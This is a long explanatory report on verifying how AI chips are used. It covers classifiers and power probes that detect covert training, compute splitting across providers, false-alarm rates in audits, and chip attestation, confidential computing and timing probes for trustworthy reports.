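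These are impressive results for a model that had never been given an example of training. The false-alarm figure offers limited reassurance, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm during that half hour of decode, but the period was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would be a serious problem at scale, because inspectors would receive about 27,000 alarms a day from a cluster of 10,000 chips if each had its own monitor.

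#### Loud and silent failures

The method depends on permitted work being recorded completely and honestly. Kimpson corrupted the recording in several ways to see whether a verifier would notice.

When Kimpson left prefill out of the recording entirely, the monitor flagged every window of prefill. With only decode in the recording, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the constant alarms on permitted work make it obvious that the monitor is useless.

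A silent failure is more dangerous because the monitor misses training and raises no alarm on declared work. Kimpson produced one by fitting the model to decode alone and then including idle time in the recording that set the threshold. Because the model had not been fitted to idle time, those periods scored high and pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes, and it raised as few alarms on declared decode as the working version.

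An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training briefly while the verifier is recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes that set the threshold made the monitor miss every window of the hardest co-located run. Adding about four minutes to the hour used for fitting hid an ordinary fine-tuning run completely.

The verifier can guard against this with a positive control, which means running some training it knows about and confirming that the alarm goes off. The monitor fitted to decode alone flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, so a single test would have exposed the fault.

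However, the control has to be about as hard to spot as the hidden work. After the 90 seconds of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have passed an easy test. A verifier therefore needs disguised examples for testing, even though the method needs none for fitting. The verifier also has to supervise the recording closely enough to rule out training, and to record on several days, because in a rougher check, a model fitted to four minutes of decode from one day flagged 29% of decode from other days.

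#### What an alarm tells the verifier

An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing something undeclared. Undisguised training, hidden training and non-AI programs all got similar scores, so an inspector can't tell from the score which one is running. The monitor also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so produced no trained model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate and may have an innocent explanation.

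The experiment also used only one chip and one language model of 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. A real cloud customer might serve dozens of models under changing demand, and the recording would have to include every one of those workloads.

The probe matters most for coarse reports. The verifier owned it, the operator could not interfere with it, and it took 200,000 samples for every reading Nvidia's tools typically supply. The experiment is good evidence that a usage signal can carry enough information to check a declaration, but it does not show that a chip's own report is trustworthy or that a monthly summary would preserve the necessary detail.

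### Splitting the work between providers

The checks so far cover only chips that one verifier can observe, so a developer can evade a compute threshold by splitting training among providers, without falsifying any readings. Suppose a rule applies above 10^26 operations and a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26. It does a third of the training at each of three providers, moving the saved weights from one to the next. Each provider can compare its records with the customer's declaration and correctly conclude that the customer used 4 × 10^25 operations there, well below the threshold.

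Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. The easiest form is to run the parts in sequence, since the training barely changes. The developer could also train copies of the model at several providers at once and exchange updates between the copies.

Heim and colleagues thought that a well-placed threshold would discourage this. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above current models, developers would have to split the next generation between more than ten providers, and few companies can supply even one share. The argument is weaker for a model only slightly above the threshold, like the one in this example, and it holds only if legislators keep raising the threshold.

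Seferis and Fist propose a more general remedy, in which providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using the same identifier for a customer across all providers. The provider first marks a job as possible training if its total operations, operations per second or bandwidth between servers exceeds a set level. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a level of 10^24 for the total, so that providers also mark the parts of a split run. The central body then adds up each customer's marked jobs, treating consecutive jobs, or simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, as a possible single run. If the total operations or combined speed is too high, it flags the customer for inspection.

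Seferis and Fist argue for the proposal from stated assumptions and did not test it on real records. Rahman and Tajdari object that it relies on each provider to classify its own workloads correctly, so a customer who can disguise training would defeat the scheme. Seferis and Fist's partial answer is that a disguise can add fake activity to a job but can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs, so crude limits on those quantities will still catch the training.

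The speed limit would also flag many innocent customers. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years. For a model of 10^26 operations, that is roughly the peak speed of 1,070 H100s, and many companies that only run inference rent more than that. The customer with twenty genuinely separate models would be flagged too, because the pooled total is the same as for one large model. Reliable classification would therefore be needed mainly to reduce the number of innocent customers flagged.

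Seferis and Fist note that their method would fail if the separate parts of a training run hardly communicated. Researchers have cut the traffic between sites by a factor of about 500 for small models, with up to a billion parameters. At frontier scale, even the reduced traffic might be large enough to notice. But a developer might instead train the parts of a mixture-of-experts model independently and combine them at the end, which would leave almost no traffic to observe during training. Traffic between sites also isn't suspicious in itself. Several AI companies already train across multiple data centres because one site can't easily supply enough electricity, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

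Pooling also creates practical problems. Records of who is training what, and when, are commercially sensitive, and Heim and colleagues warn that sharing them between competing providers could raise antitrust concerns. Providers in the United States, Europe and China would have to agree on what to exchange. If a developer does the last third of its training in its own data centre, no cloud company has a record of that part, so the pooled total will be too low unless the developer's own chips are covered as well.

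## Using usage data to choose installations for audit

Some customers will make false declarations or none at all, but usage data can still help a regulator choose which installations to audit. Software checks the readings from each installation and flags installations whose readings resemble unreported training. A flag is a reason to look more closely and doesn't establish that anyone has broken a rule.

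Heim and colleagues compare this kind of oversight with selective tax audits, in which the authority can get the information but does nothing with most of it, and inspects when something looks suspicious. But they warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if reports went to a regulator automatically. Follow-up on suspicious usage should therefore start with a simple step, such as asking the customer a question, and a visit should come last.

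### How a classifier recognises training

Workload classification means inferring the type of a workload from measurements, without seeing its code or data. It is possible because only training has a backward pass and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights, while both training and inference have a forward pass.

These steps load a chip differently. The forward and backward passes consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which draws a lot of power. The optimizer update spends most of its time moving weights in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units do less work and power draw briefly dips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update was the most distinctive feature of training.

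Training also has a distinctive pattern of memory use, because the chip must store the results of the forward pass and the planned changes to the weights. Rahman and Tajdari measure how much memory use rises in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off. They report that their classifier also learned to recognise the traffic between chips that jointly train models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Their nine readings do not include NVLink traffic, so the classifier presumably detects it through its effects on power and utilization.

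They also make a more ambitious argument based on energy. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same amount of text, and no disguise can remove the extra arithmetic without also stopping the model from learning. This is sound, but a verifier doesn't know how much text a chip has processed. An inference chip that handles three million words does about as much arithmetic as a training chip that handles one million, so energy is useful evidence only in combination with other readings.

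Simple measures of a chip's activity are also unreliable for distinguishing training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari calculated how much arithmetic an H100 did per byte moved in 286 inference configurations. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range for training. One of the closest matches was the stage in which a language model processes a user's prompt. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over time.

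Rahman and Tajdari's software first cuts the stream of readings into 30-second windows. At nine readings a second, each window contains 270 numbers, which the software turns into 166 features. Each feature is a single number that describes the whole window. Most are ordinary statistics, such as the average, spread and highest value of each reading. Others describe rhythm, such as autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series matches a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds. It is high when a pattern repeats at that interval.

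A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, then classifies the windows. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window's features, such as whether memory use rose by more than a certain amount, and then classifies the window. The trees differ because the software builds each one from a random selection of example windows and chooses each test from only a few random features. Rahman and Tajdari's forest has 400 trees. If 300 of them classify a window as training, it scores about 0.75. Whoever runs the forest sets the score at which a window is flagged.

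The version recommended for real use has two forests. The first classifies work as AI or non-AI, and the second classifies AI work as training or not. The second forest does not use absolute levels of power and memory, because those depend heavily on the chip and the model.

### Tests on ordinary and disguised work

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on 1,404 runs across nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Nearly half of the 867 training runs were disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

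The forest classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It correctly labelled 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other windows as training (its false-positive rate). A forest trained on data from eight of the GPU models was at least 99% accurate on the ninth, which matters to a regulator that has to deal with many kinds of chip.

In each of five rounds, the pair invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained their random-forest classifier. The original classifier, trained only on ordinary work, missed one disguise completely. Once retrained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. In a harder test, they left one family of disguises out of the examples to see whether the classifier would still detect it.

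The classifier recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest unseen cases, where the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. Those cases all used single GPUs, so the multi-GPU result is more relevant to large models.

But "several GPUs" meant at most eight in one machine, while a leading model needs thousands. Rahman and Tajdari also note that their corpus has no inference service with many simultaneous users. This is a serious gap for an audit scheme because such services are among the most common honest uses of large numbers of AI chips. The false-positive rate in a commercial data centre could be well above or below 3.06%.

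### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a sensor that the chip's operator doesn't control. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, taking 10 million samples a second. The traces covered 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Two random forests distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in their training data.

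That sampling rate was much higher than necessary. Most of the useful information was in fluctuations slower than 20,000 a second, and accuracy changed little when the researchers reduced the data by a factor of 256.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise on a forest trained on the other three. The forests caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip of a weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

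Gargiulo and Kulp arranged their runs so that every five-second training trace contained at least one complete weight update, which helped the classifier. A trace of a slower job might contain none and so lack the clearest sign of training.

The results also depend on the recording set-up. Kimpson, whose monitor compared a chip with recordings of its declared work, tested the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using the same type of chip as they did but a different model and sampling rate. The classifier that had learned from disguised examples labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The one that had learned only from ordinary work made that mistake in 2.4% of windows, but it missed the best-hidden training run entirely. A regulator that bought a ready-made classifier could easily face set-up differences this large, so it would have to test the classifier on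 local workloads before acting on its flags.

### One meter for a whole data centre

A regulator that only wants to know which buildings to visit may not need a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on the incoming power supply could be enough. Chips that train a model together all compute at once and then all exchange results at once, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this shared rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

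Every data-centre power reading in this study was simulated. The training simulation uses values from published measurements, including a drop of about 30% in power while chips exchange results. The team devised the inference simulation itself and has not checked it against a real facility. Its only real hardware was one A100, used mainly to estimate the overhead of some of the disguises.

The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power swings at different frequencies in each one. It then searches for a frequency that stands out and changes only slowly from frame to frame. It has to allow for some change because real training speeds up and slows down, for instance when a chip overheats. A simpler test that assumed a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% of runs whose frequency drifted slightly.

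The path-following detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training windows and raised false alarms on 1% of honest windows. The meter has to take at least two readings a second to capture the rhythm. This requirement is much easier to meet than that of a current probe, but hourly or monthly energy totals are too infrequent for detection.

Only one of the eight kinds of disguise that the team simulated hid a large share of windows, up to 73% in its strongest form. In a small experiment with real training, that form nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

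### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier's flags can be mostly wrong if covert training is rare. Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 installations and 1 in 100 is training covertly. Assume for now that Rahman and Tajdari's recall and false-positive rate apply to whole installations, each classified once.

| | Training covertly | Not training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installations | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
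| Flagged | 99 | 303 | 402 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,597 | 9,598 |

Only 99 of the 402 flags, about one in four, are correct. The general formula is

*share of correct flags = recall × p ÷ (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))*

where *p* is the share of installations that train covertly. If 1 in 10 did so, 78% of the flags would be correct. At 1 in 1,000, only 3% would be. In Rahman and Tajdari's own data the figure was 97.4%, because most of their runs really were training.

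Flags that are correct one time in four are quite good for choosing audits, though they would be unacceptable as grounds for a penalty. If the regulator can make 40 visits and picks installations at random, it will find 0.4 cases of covert training on average. If it picks from the flagged list, it will find about ten. The other 30 visits will go to firms that did nothing wrong, which is tolerable only if the visits are short and carry no presumption of guilt.

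Disguise increases both the number of covert installations missed and the share of flags that are wrong. If all 100 covert installations used a disguise that the classifier caught only 43% of the time, the regulator would miss 57 of them, and only one flag in eight would be correct. Inspectors who visited only flagged installations would never learn about those 57. A few random visits would be worthwhile because they are the only way to estimate how many covert installations the classifier misses.

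Lowering the score needed to flag an installation produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to set it low and accept the extra false positives. A cloud provider that doesn't want to annoy its customers would probably set it higher.

### From single windows to whole installations

The calculation above applies the published rates to installations, but they were measured on 30-second windows in one collection of experiments. A chip produces 86,400 such windows in 30 days. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a chip that did no training would still have about 2,640 windows classified as training, so a rule that flagged an installation after a single suspicious window would flag every installation.

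An alarm rule can require several suspicious windows instead of one, such as at least three in a group of five. If errors were independent, a chip that was training would almost always meet this condition, and an honest chip would meet it only about once in 3,700 groups. But a month contains 17,280 groups, so an honest chip would still raise about five false alarms a month.

The regulator could get better results by judging each chip over a longer period, flagging it only if more than a tenth of its windows in a month look like training. Random errors at a rate of 3% would practically never reach that level, and a chip that spent half the month on training would easily exceed it. The rule would miss training that occupied a chip for only a day or two, but that usually doesn't matter when the aim is to regulate very large training runs.

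Errors are not independent, though. A false-positive rate of 3% could mean that the classifier misreads every honest workload 3% of the time, or that it always misreads the same 3% of honest workloads. Classifying each workload repeatedly solves the problem only in the first case.

Kimpson's experiments contain examples of both. The monitor trained on recordings of declared work flagged five of 850 windows in which a language model was generating text, and each was the first window of its recording. A rule that requires several suspicious windows would ignore such errors. Kimpson tried rules from two windows in three to five in five, and all still caught every hidden episode of training. But the published classifier that labelled all prompt reading as training would have kept doing so however long the monitoring continued.

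Kimpson and colleagues use a more formal method to combine the windows from their simulated power meter. They assign each five-minute window a factor by comparing it with 5,000 windows from honest facilities. A window with a score that only 1% of honest windows reach gets a factor of 5, while an ordinary window gets a factor below 1. The test multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in a row with a factor of 5 would be enough, since their product is 3,125. For an honest facility, the product tends to shrink, so monitoring it for a long time doesn't make a false alarm inevitable.

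Over a simulated day, this test detected 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 days of honest use. Observing each of the same 10,000 installations for a day would produce 87 correct flags and about 15 wrong ones, so 85% of the flags would be correct.

That figure holds only if honest facilities behave as they do in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent loads that could have a training-like rhythm, such as a scientific program that repeats the same cycle or a group of servers that only processes prompts. They also found a regular fluctuation on a real A100 that came from the card's own power control. If 1% of honest installations had such a load and were flagged for it, there would be 99 more false flags, and the share of correct flags would fall to 43%. Observing for longer would not help, because the rhythm would persist.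 The verifier would need a list of known innocent patterns for each site, although an operator who saw the list could try to imitate one.

### Honest work that resembles covert training

Permitted fine-tuning is probably the most common hard case. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model with a smaller amount of data. It changes the model's weights, so a classifier is correct to label it as training, but the flag is useless if the rule covers only very large runs. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training, which makes it too widespread for regulators to track.

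A workload's size is therefore a better first filter than its type. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a model on 64 H100s for three days, at 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput. By the usual compute-accounting formula, the job takes about 6.6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/1,500 of the EU's threshold. The regulator can ignore it without classifying it. Heim and colleagues also recommend filtering by scale first, which removes the vast majority of workloads on a provider's machines.

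The filter works less well when many small jobs share a large building. Kimpson and colleagues partly allowed for this by including four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in their simulated honest facility when they set the alarm threshold. These jobs ran alongside the facility's inference and used about a tenth of the power. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that if a facility is allowed to run larger training jobs, the detector will find those too and can't measure how much computation each one involves.

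Scientific computing, such as climate models and molecular simulations, can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, and Ansari points out that power draw alone does not distinguish it from AI training. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power. Later studies provide some figures, but for a limited range of programs. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads and the 65 scientific runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data are a reasonable start, but a national laboratory runs far more varied software.

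The result also depends on what the monitor is designed to detect. In Kimpson's experiment, a classifier for detecting training raised no alarms during nearly an hour of busy non-AI work. The monitor for detecting departures from declared work was in alarm for 99.8% of the same period, correctly, because nobody had declared that work. Only the second system would therefore flag a laboratory that forgot to declare a simulation.

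Idle chips are mostly easy to classify, since they draw little power and do no arithmetic, but their signal is so weak that small disturbances can affect the result. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. A regulator may also be interested in a building full of idle chips for reasons unrelated to training, such as whether someone is stockpiling hardware, but a training classifier isn't designed to detect that.

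Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, is the hardest case because it mixes inference with training. If the same chips alternate between the two, some time windows will look like inference and others like training. If the developer uses separate groups of chips, the group that generates attempts could look like a chatbot service all month. A classifier would correctly label that group's work as inference, but the label would be misleading because the work is part of training a model.

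None of the three classification studies lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training runs, so their accuracy figures offer little guidance on it. In 2024, Heim and colleagues treated it as a form of "enhancement", a stage between training and deployment that refines a finished model with a smaller data set. If the attempts generated during reinforcement learning count towards a compute threshold, a regulator has to establish that the two groups of chips are working together, perhaps from the traffic between them, before it can add up the total. If they don't count, a developer could do most of a model's computing in a form that the threshold doesn't cover.

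### Whether the distinction will keep its meaning

A classifier that detects training is useful only as long as training looks different from inference and the law treats the two differently. Ansari doubts that either condition can be relied on. As training and inference become more alike in design, their usage data may become harder to tell apart. If models gain more of their abilities after the main training run, the boundary between training and inference may stop being a good basis for regulation.

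The physical difference looks more durable than the legal one. A model that learns by adjusting its weights still needs a backward pass and an update, and those steps will continue to use power, memory and communication. Their share of a project's time may change, though, and if it shrinks, a classifier that recognises every update could miss most of the computing that went into the model.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a follow-up published five months later, describes how models increasingly gain abilities after training. Developers can let a model use more computing power on each question, or connect it to tools and a memory so it can carry out longer tasks. They can also compress it to run on ordinary consumer hardware, away from any data centre that a regulator might monitor. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked US order apply only to training, not inference.

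Ansari gives the illustrative example of an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training if the model had to answer in a single pass. With repeated attempts or longer reasoning during use, 10^24 operations might be enough. In an audit scheme, the classifier could correctly identify the training run and the compute estimate could correctly place it below the threshold, but the regulator would then have no reason to look at a model with the ability that the threshold was meant to catch.

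A regulator could respond by flagging very large amounts of inference as well. Heim and colleagues note that the compute used for inference is related to how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work, and the same readings can give a rough total of that compute. But a popular homework helper and a dangerous system might have the same total. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know which model was running and what people were using it for, and power and memory readings don't include that information.

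## Whether a chip's report about itself can be trusted

A classifier is no use if someone has falsified the readings it receives. In an ordinary data centre, NVML's values pass through the driver and the host computer's operating system before any monitor receives them. Whoever administers the machine can alter them or switch off the program that collects them. Even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its own use, according to Monfared and colleagues. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their accuracy figures hold only if the counters are trustworthy, and that software alone can't make the counters trustworthy.

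### Tenants and owners

The risk of a false report depends on who administers the machine. A customer renting computing time from a cloud provider normally controls only its own programs. The provider controls the hardware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. Such a customer can disguise its job but can't rewrite what the provider reads from the chips. An operator that owns the hardware can do both, because it runs all the software and decides which job goes on which chip.

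Large AI developers don't fit clearly into either group. Nvidia documents an arrangement for AI labs on dedicated servers in which the tenant controls the host and all its software, and doesn't have to trust the owner of the infrastructure. Such a tenant reads its own counters, as an owner would. Virtual machines, the software-defined computers that share a physical server, can work similarly. If the provider assigns a whole GPU to one, the driver runs inside it, on the customer's side.

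Some providers are also promising to limit their own access to customers' servers. In 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, announced a framework under which customers decide when its staff may access their servers, and access ends when the approved work is finished. This is good for privacy, but it weakens the arrangement Heim and colleagues had in mind, in which the provider compares a customer's declaration with its own readings. The provider would still have data from its bills, network equipment and power meters.

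### What a trustworthy report needs

Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that a chip needs before a regulator could rely on its telemetry.

The monitor needs a protected path to the counters so that it receives the values the hardware recorded. It could run in an isolated area next to the GPU's firmware, or read the counters through firmware that the chip checks at start-up. Many chips already do this check, known as secure boot, and run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

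A chip's reports have to be signed and recent. A signature from a key inside the hardware shows which chip sent a report, and changing the report afterwards invalidates the signature. But a report from March would still carry a valid signature in June, so the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has just chosen, and the chip includes it in the signed reply.

The monitoring software also needs checking, including the classifier's settings and the code that turns readings into features. If an operator could substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference, the chip would sign and securely transmit the wrong labels.

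These protections are worth little separately. A signature on a false number proves only where the false number came from.

A verifier must also decide what to do about a chip that sends nothing. The gap may be innocent, as when an engineer pauses collection to use a profiler. For sealed hardware, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any device that misses its schedule. For this to work, the verifier still needs a registry of the chips that should be reporting.

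### How attestation works

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and the firmware it runs to someone at a distance. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how the company's current GPUs do it. With the verifier's nonce added, the exchange goes as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a private signing key into the GPU. Software, firmware and the host computer never get to see it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signatures.
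2. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce.
3. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs the measurements together with the nonce. A measurement here is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, which comes out differently if anyone changes the file. The server's main processor adds measurements of its own.
4. The verifier, or an Nvidia service acting for it, checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values for unmodified firmware.
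5. If everything matches, the model's owner can release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts the model.

A successful check shows that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware, but not how it is being used. An idle chip and one in the middle of a training run would produce the same measurements.

Nvidia describes attestation as typically happening once, at start-up. This suits a customer who wants to know that a machine is safe before sending a model to it, but a regulator wants to know how the chip is used over the following month. For that, the chip would need to repeat the attestation or sign each usage report with a key it created during an attested session.

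Someone must also vouch for the public keys and reference values, and today that is mainly Nvidia. An American regulator might accept this, but the parties to a treaty might not. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party watch the manufacturing process and publish its own table of keys, so outsiders can compare the tables.

### Releasing only the answer

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Nvidia calls its version confidential computing. The isolation is mainly meant to protect models and data, but it could also protect a utilization monitor and its readings.

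The verifier and the customer would first agree on a monitoring program that both can read and test. The program would run inside the protected environment, and attestation would confirm that it is the agreed version. It would read the counters, add up the operations or apply a classifier, and sign the result, which could be a total, a category or a yes or no. The detailed readings would never leave the environment.

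For large jobs, the chips have to combine their figures first. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose that devices exchange authenticated messages until they can support one joint claim, for example that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations. If 10,000 chips together performed 1.04 × 10^25 operations in a month, the regulator would learn that the total was above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not by how much or how the work was spread over the month.

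This offers protection only if the threshold is fixed in advance. A verifier who could choose a new threshold for each question could halve the range of possible values each time, narrowing it about a thousandfold after ten questions.

An answer of this kind is easier to trust than a category the customer fills in. The recipient still can't check it against the readings, but knows which classifier produced it and can test that classifier on examples. Any mistakes the classifier makes will at least be the same for everyone.

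The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on related records of how a developer trained a model. As Petrie and Aarne describe EQTY's approach, keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start. These keys also sign a session key, which signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the complete logs can check them against the signatures.

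An auditor sees a great deal in that form of the check. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to automate it instead. The developer could build its model through an interface that blocks forbidden workloads. A program could scan the code and usage data for signs of a forbidden workload. Or the developer could make a specific claim that the program tests, such as a limit on operations. The session key would then sign a certificate that the job passed, and nobody outside would need to see the model.

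This makes it harder to falsify the record of a job, but the developer can still run other jobs outside the protected environment. The regulator therefore has to check whether the certified jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time.

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments, in some cases cheaply, and Nvidia doesn't design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne still think the approach could be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. They don't consider it adequate against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access to the machines.

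### What Nvidia's chips support at the end of 2026

Much of the policy literature describes confidential computing as limited to a single GPU, which would make it almost irrelevant to frontier training. As late as April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it did not support jobs on several GPUs. According to an early Nvidia release note, the next generation of chips, Blackwell, also supported only one B200 per protected virtual machine.

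Those accounts are out of date. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, and the largest protected group now spans a whole rack.

| Hardware | GPUs in one protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers (Hopper) | 8, along with four switches | Not encrypted |
| HGX B200 and B300 servers (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
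| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack (Rubin) | 72, along with 36 main processors | Inside the protected group |

On the Hopper servers, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Confidential containers, which are packaged programs that each run in a small protected virtual machine, can also use multiple GPUs. Nvidia's *Release Notes* list the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use with these containers.

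Nvidia's newest racks, Vera Rubin, are only beginning to reach customers. They are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, but cloud providers don't necessarily offer confidential mode on racks that support it. CoreWeave says it intends to provide Nvidia's third-generation confidential computing, starting with selected dedicated servers.

A leading training run is also far larger than a rack. A job on 10,000 GPUs would occupy about 139 NVL72 racks. To get one answer about the whole job, a verifier would need a monitoring program on each rack, and the racks would have to authenticate each other and combine their totals. Protection for a single rack is a useful part of such a system, but much of the system remains to be built.

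Confidential mode no longer slows chips much, at least for inference. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its own tests of a large Qwen language model on B300s, confidential mode reduced tokens processed per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and how many requests the chips handled at once. Those tests did not include training.

The bigger problem for a regulator is that the technology protects other parties. In *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, Nvidia describes model owners, infrastructure providers and data owners who don't trust one another, but doesn't include regulators among them. A model owner wants assurance that an administrator can't copy the weights, and a hospital wants assurance that nobody can read its patients' records.

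The difficulty is clearest with dedicated servers, where the arrangement keeps the infrastructure owner out and trusts the tenant's software and administrators, even though the tenant is the party whose claims a regulator wants to check. Attestation could still support monitoring there, but only if the tenant agreed to run a program it couldn't alter and the verifier accepted reports only from that program.

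### Timing a chip's answers

Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid relying on any trusted components. They give a GPU a task that requires a known amount of work and measure how long it takes to reply. If the GPU is busy with something else, the reply is late. In the hardest setting they consider, the operator may have modified both the host and the GPU's firmware.

The method is well suited to detecting the lie that matters most, that a busy chip is idle. To tell that lie convincingly, the operator has to deliver a correct answer quickly, which takes real computing power. The operator can always delay a reply, but that makes the chip look busier than it is.

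They designed four such probes, each for a different part of the chip.

| Probe | Task | Part of the chip under test |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until the hash of one falls below a target | General-purpose arithmetic units and memory |
| Verifiable delay function | Do a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result | General-purpose arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices until a result meets a target | Tensor cores |
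| Memory test | Calculate a hash from data stored in the GPU's main memory | Main memory |

The time a chip takes to solve a proof-of-work puzzle depends on luck, since it might find a suitable input on its first try or its thousandth. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average over *N* puzzles has a typical relative error of 1/√*N*. A verifier would need about 400 puzzles to detect a 10% slowdown at two standard errors. The delay function has a fixed number of steps, so its timing varies much less and fewer samples are enough.

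The verifier sets the lowest rate at which the chip should complete rounds of puzzles. The chip passes if its average time per round is no longer than the inverse of that rate. For example, if the chip should complete at least one round every two seconds, it passes with an average of two seconds or less.

Checking the answers has to take far less computation than producing them, or the verifier would need its own data centre. For proof of work, the verifier only has to calculate one hash. For the matrices, which have 32,768 rows and columns, the researchers used Freivalds' algorithm. To check a claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and sees whether the answer equals *C* × *r*. Five rounds take less than 1/2,000 of the arithmetic in the full multiplication, and a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance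 of passing all five.

#### What the probes detected

The team ran the proof-of-work probe on a T4, a small data-centre GPU, while the chip was also running a language model. A model occupying about 2 GB of memory delayed the replies moderately, and one occupying about 9 GB delayed them more. The delay function also responded to the load on the T4. On an H100, the matrix puzzle slowed most when it ran alongside models that used the tensor cores heavily.

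In the memory test, the verifier loads 60 GB of random data onto an H100 and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that the chip can calculate only from that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, it has to come back over a much slower connection. This delayed the reply by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network. A model with 72 billion parameters was too big to fit on the chip alongside the test data, so it forced part of the data out, and the verifier could detect this from the late replies.

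Over ten minutes, the three continuous probes increased power draw and memory use and competed with the language model for the chip. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but its data fills three quarters of the memory on an 80 GB H100, so an honest customer would lose most of the memory it had paid for.

Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. They set no formal thresholds and report no false-positive or false-negative rates. They ran the probes alongside language-model inference, so the experiments show that a chip's load affects its replies, but they don't show that the probes can distinguish training from inference.

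Another problem is identifying which chip sent a reply. The researchers explored a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences between GPU models. Two H100s would have the same fingerprint, so it can't distinguish among an operator's thousands of identical chips. The researchers consider this acceptable for their purposes, but a regulator checking one particular installation would need more than the fingerprint. The regulator could challenge every chip there at the same moment, but this would interrupt all the legitimate work.

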